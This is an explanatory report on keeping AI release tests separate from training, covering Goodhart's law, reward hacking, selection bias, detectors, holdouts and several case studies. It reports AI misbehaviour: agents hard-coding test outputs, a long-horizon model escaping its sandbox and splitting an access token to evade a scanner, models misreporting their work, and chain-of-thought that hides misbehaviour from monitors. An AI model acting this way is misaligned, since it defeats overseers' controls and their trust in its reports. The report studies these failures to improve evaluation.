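# Keeping release tests separate from training: holdouts, human review and independent evaluation of AI graders

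## How a test loses its value when a model is trained to pass it

Companies that build language models score the models' output during training, to determine which answers become more likely, and again before release, to help people decide whether the finished model is good and safe enough for the public. A grader is anything that produces these scores, such as a set of unit tests that runs code the model has written, a person who rates answers, a thumbs-up button in a chat window, or a second language model with marking instructions (a model judge). A candidate is a version of a model that the company is considering for release. The release gate is the collection of test results and judgements used to decide whether to release the candidate.

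A pass on a release test is useful evidence only because bad candidates tend to fail. If a developer trains hard enough on the test's grader, bad candidates start to pass too, and the score keeps rising but no longer separates good candidates from bad ones. Developers will naturally want to train on the same grader they use for release tests, because graders that track quality are expensive.

### How a grader shapes a model

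Reinforcement learning is the standard way of turning scores into changes in a model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers adapting its models to their own tasks, describes a simple version of the process. The system takes a prompt from a dataset, and the model writes several answers to it. A grader gives each answer a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine what it writes) so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The process repeats for each prompt, often with several passes through the dataset.

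In the guide's worked example, the model answers questions about the security practices of a fictional company. Half of the score comes from a plain check that the model chose the right label out of "yes", "no" and "needs review". The other half comes from a model judge, which compares the written explanation with a reference answer and awards between zero and one. (OpenAI is winding this product down, but the loop works the same way elsewhere.)

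The algorithm uses only the score, so if the model judge in that example gives slightly too much credit to long explanations, training will push the model towards length as readily as towards accuracy. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. OpenAI's companion page, *Graders*, recommends checking for it by having human experts mark the model's work too. A model that exploits a flaw in the judge will score well with the judge and badly with the experts. The experts' marks are an independent score, meaning a second measurement of the same quality by a grader that had no part in training or selection.

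In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997. Most people now know it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure is useful because, under ordinary conditions, it moves together with something that is harder to observe. Pressure on the measure changes those conditions, so the two may stop moving together. When a model's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, the model has overfitted to its grader, and people in the field often say that it has "Goodharted" the metric.

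The results of a release test can influence a model by three routes. A developer can train on the score directly, produce many candidates and keep whichever scores best, or read the results and then change the training data, prompts or grader before the next run. Only direct training uses an algorithm to adjust the model's weights in response to the score, but the other two routes can also make the test less reliable.

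### Training on the score

With direct training, every update moves the model a little further towards whatever the grader rewards. How that goes wrong depends on why the grader's scores matched the goal in the first place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how far real quality falls behind as a model trains on an imperfect grader, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training on that grader produces longer answers that are no more informative, because length was correlated with quality but never caused it. This is "causal" Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's widely used classification.

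A different problem, "extremal" Goodhart, arises when a grader agrees with the goal over the range of answers that people normally write but not outside it. *Embedded Agency* compares this with the difference between interpolating within one's data and extrapolating beyond it, and adds that the divergence is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A model judge that marks ordinary essays sensibly may do something absurd with a kind of essay that nobody had written before the training run began. Moderate training may never produce such essays, but heavy training is more likely to.

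In the "adversarial" kind, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it, adversaries game the chosen proxy. The 2022 paper on reward models states that its experiments were not expected to capture this because the models were too weak to carry out such strategies, and it warns against extrapolating the results to stronger models. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, lists tricks that coding agents now use during tests, such as writing the expected outputs straight into the code or exploiting quirks of the program that runs the tests. In 24% of its attempts on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, one open model searched the project's version history for the future change that fixed the bug.

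El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a partial mathematical answer to how much damage a developer should expect from optimising a measure. They study the gap between the true goal and the measure, and how the correlation between goal and measure changes as the measure increases. In their "weak" version of the law, further optimisation becomes useless for the goal, and in their "strong" version it becomes harmful. Which version applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur, and long tails favour the harmful version. If this carries over to graders, a judge with many small errors is a safer training target than one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives full marks to very bad answers, even though the second would look better on most accuracy checks.

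### Reading the results and changing the recipe

Human judgement also passes information from a test into training, though more slowly than an algorithm does and with less information per step. The fourth of the five steps in OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning is to evaluate checkpoints (saved copies of the model from partway through training) and revise the data or the grader if necessary. According to Lambert, developers at the big laboratories use benchmark scores to make every training decision, including the mix of data and which checkpoint to release. He estimates that a laboratory "hillclimbs" on about 50 priority tests, meaning that it keeps adjusting the training recipe to raise its scores on them.

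Suppose a candidate model fails 30 items on a release test, and someone notices that most of the failures involve arithmetic with dates. The team adds a few thousand date exercises to the training data, and the next candidate passes. That may well be a real improvement, and it makes sense for engineers to fix a known fault. But the team has fixed only faults that this test could reveal, so the next score will overstate how well the model does on everything else.

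Adaptive reuse means using the same test again after earlier results on it have influenced the model or its developers. There are known limits on how many times a developer can do this before the test set stops giving reliable scores. Outsiders can't tell how much adaptive reuse has affected a given score. Lambert complains that no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it kept out of development and which ones it optimized for.

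### Keeping the best of ten

A test can also lose value when a developer uses it to pick the best of several finished models. This looks like the least harmful route because nobody trains on the test or changes the training recipe.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and each would pass 80% of an endless supply of test items. On a release test of 400 items, luck moves each candidate's score away from 80%. The typical size of that movement, the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the centre, so a developer who keeps the highest scorer will see a score of about 83% on average, even though that candidate's true pass rate is 80%. Its expected score on 400 fresh items is 80%.

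If the gate requires a score of 83%, each of these ten candidates has about a 7% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of them passes is slightly more than half.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's average luck, in standard errors | Inflation on a 400-item test | Inflation on a 1,600-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
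| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

Score inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, which is one reason selection does less harm than direct training. A longer test reduces inflation more than a shorter list of candidates does, because quadrupling the number of test items halves it.

This calculation assumes that the candidates' luck is independent and that they are all equally good. Candidates that take the same 400 items share part of their luck, because an easy set of items is easy for all of them, and shared luck cannot make one candidate beat another. If half of the variance from luck is shared, the test overstates the winner by about 2.2 points instead of 3.1. Real candidates also differ in quality. Suppose their true pass rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise. The best of ten will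 then score about 84.4% on average and have a true pass rate of about 82.2%. The developer was right to pick the winner, which is 2.2 points better than the average candidate, but its test score is still 2.2 points too high.

*Embedded Agency* calls this case "regressional" Goodhart and compares it to drafting basketball players on height alone. Height predicts ability, but the tallest player is probably not the best. The paper describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". In the example above, that means treating only half of the winner's lead over the average as real. The correction works if the developer knows how much of the spread between candidates is noise and how many candidates there were.

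The amount of noise varies a lot between real benchmarks. During the Olmo 3 project, Lambert and his colleagues ran the same tests three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Picking the best of ten identical models would add about 2.3 points on GPQA and 0.3 on MMLU from rerun noise alone, not counting the luck of which questions are in the set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks to show that a more elaborate statistical model often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current methods. But no statistical method can correct for unsuccessful candidates that a developer didn't report.

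### Selecting on a detector, and training against it

For a safety check that returns only pass or fail, the number of bad candidates among those that pass matters more than a few points of score inflation.

Suppose 20% of the candidate models from a training process are bad in a way that matters, for example because they deceive users when that helps finish a task. The developer has a detector that flags 90% of bad candidates and mistakenly flags 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 20 of the 200 bad ones and 760 of the 800 good ones pass. So 2.6% of the candidates that pass are bad (20 of 780), down from 20% before the test.

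Now the developer trains the model with a penalty for every flag from the detector. The model can attract fewer flags by no longer being bad or by being bad in ways the detector misses. Suppose the share of bad candidates stays at 20%, but the detector now catches 30% of them instead of 90%. Then 140 bad candidates pass alongside the 760 good ones, so 15.6% of passing candidates are bad, about six times the previous share. Flags have fallen from 220 to 100 per thousand candidates, which would look like progress on a dashboard.

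Matt MacDermott made the general case in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. He supposes that only 10% of training ideas yield an aligned model (one that has the goals its developers intended), and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If a developer tests each model once, at the end of training, and responds to a failure by discarding the model and trying another idea at random, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, MacDermott expects that chance to stay at about 10%, the same as with no test. This is because he assumes that every misaligned model that fails the test has a similar, equally misaligned model that passes, which training can reach with a small change.

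He also describes two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob puts the same sentence on a poster that offers the money for a translation, and the first passer-by looks up the answer. Both used the same test, but Bob told people what was on it and gave them a reason to pass.

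Throwing candidates away and trying again doesn't have the same effect as Bob's poster, because the discarded candidates have no influence on the next one. In the example with 20% bad candidates, each draw has a 2% chance of being bad and passing, a 76% chance of being good and passing, and a 22% chance of failing. After a failure, the developer draws again with the same odds. The chance that the process eventually ends with a bad candidate is 0.02 + 0.22 × 0.02 + 0.22² × 0.02 and so on, which adds up to 0.02 / 0.78, or 2.6%. Even if the developer rejects a hundred candidates in a row, the eventual pass is just as trustworthy.

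That argument depends on the draws being independent, and in practice they mostly aren't, because a developer who rejects a candidate uses nearly the same data, code and recipe for the next run. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott on the same forum, calls the assumption of independent trials "very unrealistic" and points out that each failure should lower one's opinion of the whole approach.

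In an extreme case, the recipe is either sound and every candidate is good, or unsound and every candidate is bad, with a 20% chance that it is unsound. A candidate that passes on the first try then has a 2.6% probability of being bad, as before. If the first candidate failed and the second passed, the probability is 32%. If it took three tries, it is 90%, because a sound recipe almost never fails twice in a row. A developer who keeps going until something passes will always get a pass, and 20% of the time the model will be bad, just as if there had been no detector. Real training runs fall somewhere between this case and the urn. The number of earlier failures is therefore part of the evidence, and a report that gives only the final pass omits it.

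Another weakness in the argument is that developers learn from the failure. MacDermott concedes that people use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next one, and that they usually push for the highest score they can get, whereas his argument assumes a fixed threshold. He thinks ordinary machine learning is still much closer to random search than to direct training, and that overfitting to a validation set (the data developers use to choose between models) is far less of a problem in practice. That seems right for small adjustments, but it is less clear for a developer who studies the transcripts of a failed safety test and writes training examples aimed at exactly those transcripts, which is direct training with a person in the loop.

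The reply's main objection is that training on the detector may also make candidates more likely to be aligned before the test, and this is a good point. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the aligned models' pass rate to the misaligned models' pass rate. Training on the detector lowers that ratio, but a developer who cares about the released model should care about the product. The gain in the starting odds would have to be large, though. In the example above, if training cuts detection to 30%, it would also have to reduce the share of bad candidates from 20% to about 3.4% just to match the 2.6% of passing models that are misaligned when the detector is left out of training.

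The reply suggests that timing matters. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool a check, so training against the check then might shape the model's values before they settle. Late in training, the same pressure may only teach it to fake them. Training can also make misaligned models more likely to pass than aligned ones, in which case the test is worse than useless and the developer would do better to use the first model it trains. Both posts argue from probability theory and report no experiments, so they leave the size of these effects open. The reply ends with a practical suggestion that fits both positions, which is to use a good detector on throwaway runs, learn which training ideas produce bad models, and drop those ideas.

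Holding a test back from training does not make up for a poor training process. MacDermott gives an example in which only 1% of models are aligned and the test passes aligned models just twice as often as the rest. Even if the developer holds that test back, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Keeping the evidence independent

The basic tool against all three routes is the holdout, which is test material kept out of training and out of the developers' day-to-day choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends splitting a test's items into three separate sets. Evaluators use a handful of items, perhaps two to five, to explore how the model behaves, and 70–80%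 to tune prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20–30% for one final measurement and should not look at those items before then. The guide is about outside evaluators who are trying to get the best performance out of a finished model. It ranks tuning on the same items used for the reported results among the most common and consequential mistakes in that work.

Holding out items makes the final score less precise. If 100 of 400 items go into the final set, the standard error at an 80% pass rate is 4 points, compared with 2 points for all 400. The guide therefore treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the set is usually what matters.

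A holdout also has to resemble the situation the developer cares about. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that predicts misalignment from a model's training data. Its designers compared a simple statistical method with several flexible ones by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a true case above a false one (0.5 is guessing). On validation data the flexible methods reached up to 0.95 and the simple one 0.92. But that data came only from weaker models, and the system had to forecast stronger ones. So the designers chose by repeatedly leaving out one training model and forecasting it from the others, which favoured the simple method. They froze every choice and ran the final test once. On the stronger models the simple method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones between 0.74 and 0.77, so choosing by validation score would have given them a worse forecaster.

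Contamination happens when test material, or close copies of it, reaches the training data. It can happen by accident, because training sets are huge and test questions circulate on the internet. The usual check is to search the training and test sets for shared runs of words. The Tülu 3 team used such methods and found that several popular open training sets overlapped with well-known tests. One of them, a large mathematics collection, contained material from the MATH benchmark. Lambert also cites researchers who found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved the benchmark scores of some Qwen models, which he thinks only contamination of the underlying model can explain. The Network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk.

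Keeping a test secret does not prevent evaluation awareness, which is a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that behaves differently in tests can pass a holdout that no one has leaked. The same guide warns that suspicion can affect a model's behaviour even if the model never mentions it, and that researchers do not yet have a settled way of measuring unspoken suspicion. With contamination, by contrast, the developer at least knows what to search for.

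When developers call a test "independent", they may mean any of four things, and each deals with a different problem.

Different data means new items with the same grader. Using it removes the winner's luck from the best-of-ten calculation and exposes a model that has memorised the old items. It doesn't fix a flaw in the grader, so a model judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on the new items too.

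A different grader deals with that flaw if the two graders make different mistakes. Suppose the developer from the earlier example adds a second detector as good as the first. If the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the share of bad candidates among those that pass both falls from 2.6% to about 0.3%. If they miss the same candidates and wrongly flag the same ones, the share stays at 2.6%. Two model judges built on the same underlying model could easily share mistakes. One way to find out is to check each judge against human judgements on a representative sample, as the Network's guide tells evaluators to do.

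The people who run the final test are not the ones who built or tuned the candidate. The builders never see the items or detailed results, so they cannot gradually fit the model to the test through their choices. This separation also takes the decision away from engineers who have spent three months raising a score and want to believe in it. But if the builders receive a full list of failures after every attempt, they will be training on the test within a few rounds, whoever runs it.

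An outside assessor has no stake in the launch date, at least when the developer isn't paying. But outside testing does little by itself if the assessor uses a public benchmark whose questions are already in the training data. NIST (2026) has started a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, that changes both the assessor and the data. Developers can volunteer their models for testing on blind data in an environment that NIST controls, and NIST supplies the metrics and scoring.

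## Two release decisions at OpenAI: GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and then used the same kind of ratings to help decide whether to release it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, four days after the rollback began.

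### A reward made of thumbs

OpenAI builds each GPT-4o update from many small changes to the training process. Its teams test the changes separately, combine them into one model, and run that model through the release checks. In the last stage of training, OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

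The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations). OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings had seemed a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was or how much influence it lost.

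Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used its predictions as the reward. Reward models usually learn from raters' choices between two answers, whereas a thumb rates a single answer. Lambert thinks training then over-optimised GPT-4o against this reward model, because reinforcement learning with several rewards optimises whichever is simplest. He hasn't seen the system, but his guess fits OpenAI's account. He also quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is how thumbs work, and a user who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job and start a business is not a neutral judge of the reply.

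### What the release checks measured

OpenAI describes four kinds of check, the last of which is an A/B test. A small share of users get the new model, and the company compares their responses with those of users who still have the old one.

| Check | What it measured | Overlap with the training reward | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | None described | Generally good |
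| Expert testing | The judgement of model designers who had spent a lot of time with the model | None described | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None described | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Thumbs in both | Users liked the model |

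Suppose that 70% of the ratings on balanced answers are thumbs-up, and 76% of the ratings on flattering ones. With 10,000 ratings for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points, so the flattering model wins by nearly ten standard errors. That is an accurate measurement of what users liked. It contains no information about whether the answers were any good, and a million more ratings wouldn't add any. (OpenAI hasn't published its real figures.)

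Side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings all depend on whether people enjoy the answers in the moment, so a flattering model does well on all three. The first two are therefore not independent of the new reward, even though they are different data from the thumbs ratings.

Only the expert testers' reactions suggested a problem, and only faintly. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered withholding the update based on these remarks alone, but decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

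Lambert finds the decision understandable. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals before release, nearly all good, and researchers have learned to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Models that seem a little odd are common. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor, and it stayed in use. If testers feel uneasy about half of all candidates, their unease is weak evidence against any one of them. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't judge how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

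The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, users had reported problems such as ChatGPT endorsing a decision to stop taking medication.

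### What OpenAI blamed, and what it promised

OpenAI blames several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It also blames the lack of a release test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discourages the behaviour and some OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. It does not claim that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem, or that counting thumbs in both places was why nobody caught it.

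The lack of a sycophancy test seems to explain the release better than the overlap between the A/B test and the training reward. The offline evaluations also looked good, and OpenAI describes no overlap between them and the training reward. Even a test that is independent of training can miss a fault it doesn't measure. If OpenAI had only removed thumbs from the A/B test, it would still have had happy users, good offline scores and a few uneasy testers, and it would probably have launched the update. A sycophancy test that played no part in training would have been much more likely to stop it.

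The system prompt may also have been a cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, reports that an OpenAI model designer wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Changing the prompt reduced the sycophancy, but OpenAI withdrew the model anyway, which suggests that the prompt was not the whole problem.

OpenAI promised these reforms:

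- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block one.
- It would block launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch.
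- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The most important of these commitments is to block launches on qualitative signals, which reverses the April decision. But OpenAI did not promise to remove thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the reward or the A/B test, or to keep the new sycophancy evaluations out of training. Training against those evaluations would recreate the original problem of using the same signal for training and release testing, even though the grader would be better.

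Georgetown Law's technologists noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently. They also asked what score a model needed for release, how the April update had scored, and who had approved it.

### Pausing the long-horizon model

In 2026 OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations hadn't caught.

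In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

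In another case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI's checks on single actions were a poor defence.

OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of one action at a time. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill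 if it had not timed out.

The replay is better understood as a check that known faults hadn't come back than as a holdout, because OpenAI had already studied these failures when it designed the safeguards. The several weeks of restored access that followed are more useful evidence, since staff brought new tasks. OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in that time, although its monitoring and staff could have missed some. It also found that improving on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Comparing evaluation results with real use is the right check, but OpenAI gives no figures for either.

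The episode is partial evidence that OpenAI kept its 2025 promise, because a few observed incidents outweighed evaluations that had found nothing wrong. But an escape from a sandbox is much harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something is off, and no public launch date was at stake.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it its most aligned model yet. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, supports this with a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

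The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the predecessor, including failures to disclose accurately what the model had done, and that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points.

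Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. The article describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. The long-horizon model's hour-long search for a way out of its sandbox is an example of this trade-off.

OpenAI had clearly changed how it treated deception in release decisions. In May 2025 it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they didn't directly block launches. In September 2026 it gave deception as a reason for holding back its most advanced model.

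The GPT-6.1 Astra decision doesn't test the harder part of OpenAI's promise, which was to block a launch on human judgement even when the metrics look good. The model had regressed on key safety metrics, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. During the summer, its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity benchmark. On 20 September another agent, not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week as the announcement, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. Nobody outside the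 company can tell whether the same test results would have stopped a launch without this pressure.

GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. OpenAI's list of releases in early November included two cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September) and GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), but not Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it couldn't do. The comparison is with an older small model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra would have met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

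On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed the paused training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

### Whether the tests stayed out of training

Neither Jain's published remarks nor the press accounts of the decision cover whether OpenAI excluded from training the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. The nearest evidence is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the previous model. OpenAI revised it on 9 September to clarify how its alignment tests relate to training.

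| Test | What counts as a failure | Result at maximum reasoning effort | Relation to GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Trying to get around a second model that has just refused a command | GPT-5.6 Sol 5%, GPT-6 Astra 0% | Built after training and not used in it |
| Warnings | Trying to get around access errors and similar barriers | GPT-5.6 Sol 64%, GPT-6 Astra 19% | Built after training |
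| Honeypot | Attacking planted, off-limits targets during extremely hard hacking tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol 55.4%, GPT-6 Astra 0% | No training tasks aimed at it, but training penalised cheating elsewhere |
| Coding deception | Misleading claims in the final report on a coding task | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate about four times GPT-6 Astra's | Not stated |
| Broken search tool | Failing to admit that the search tool didn't work | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate about ten times GPT-6 Astra's | Not stated |

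A test built after training ends cannot have influenced that training, so the Auto-review and Warnings results are good evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The honeypot result is somewhat weaker evidence. OpenAI had trained the model not to cheat and wanted to know whether that training carried over to an unfamiliar situation. The result was encouraging, but OpenAI warns that two planted targets in unusually hard tasks provide limited evidence about anything else. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations and found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on.

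OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its staff's real work rather than written as tests. The model received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags came from a grader that judged the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI reports in the same card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that had become harder to see, though how much is unclear from the card.

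GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its work honestly. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explains how three tests of staying within authority (Auto-review, Warnings and honeypot) relate to training, but it doesn't explain this for the two tests of honest reporting. Those explanations apply only to GPT-6 Astra. By the time OpenAI was testing the next generation, the three tests already existed and its developers had seen the results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists all three again. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, which may have made them partly new.

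This gap matters less than it might seem for the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Training on a test usually makes it easier to pass, so a model that fails has probably failed for a real reason, even if the test leaked into training. Keeping tests separate from training matters much more for the model that OpenAI released afterwards.

The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is mixed. According to OpenAI's own summary, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This is close to one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", so the company was at least measuring something similar. But press accounts of the September decision give no failure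 rates or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the model OpenAI held back or whether OpenAI lowered its standard.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which makes its pass weaker evidence. It followed a failed candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base through more reinforcement learning to produce later GPT-6 models. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that work, the two models share much of their training, so the earlier failure counts against the later pass. Any other candidates that failed between September and November would count against it too.

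## Picking a launch version by leaderboard score: Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

In April 2025, the month of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, Meta launched the Llama 4 family of models and advertised it with a score that was also based on users' votes. The score came from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public website that ranks language models. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie.

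### From votes to a rating

Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena's operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives each language model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The operators then calculate the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins two votes out of three against model B, and B wins three out of four against model C. Their strengths are in the ratio 6:3:1, so A should beat C in six votes out of seven, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

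The published score puts these strengths on the logarithmic scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

The calculation assumes that the votes used for each score are a fair sample of the model's performance. A developer breaks that assumption by entering several models and publishing only the highest score.

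### The model Meta ranked and the model it released

Meta's launch announcement, which the blogger Willison quotes, reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which put that version second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The public could not download it. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Meta's documentation described this version as "optimized for conversationality".

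Arena's operators added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matchups. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

Chatbot Arena's operators have a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, called style control. With it, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from a friendlier tone, content that voters liked, or some other difference between the models.

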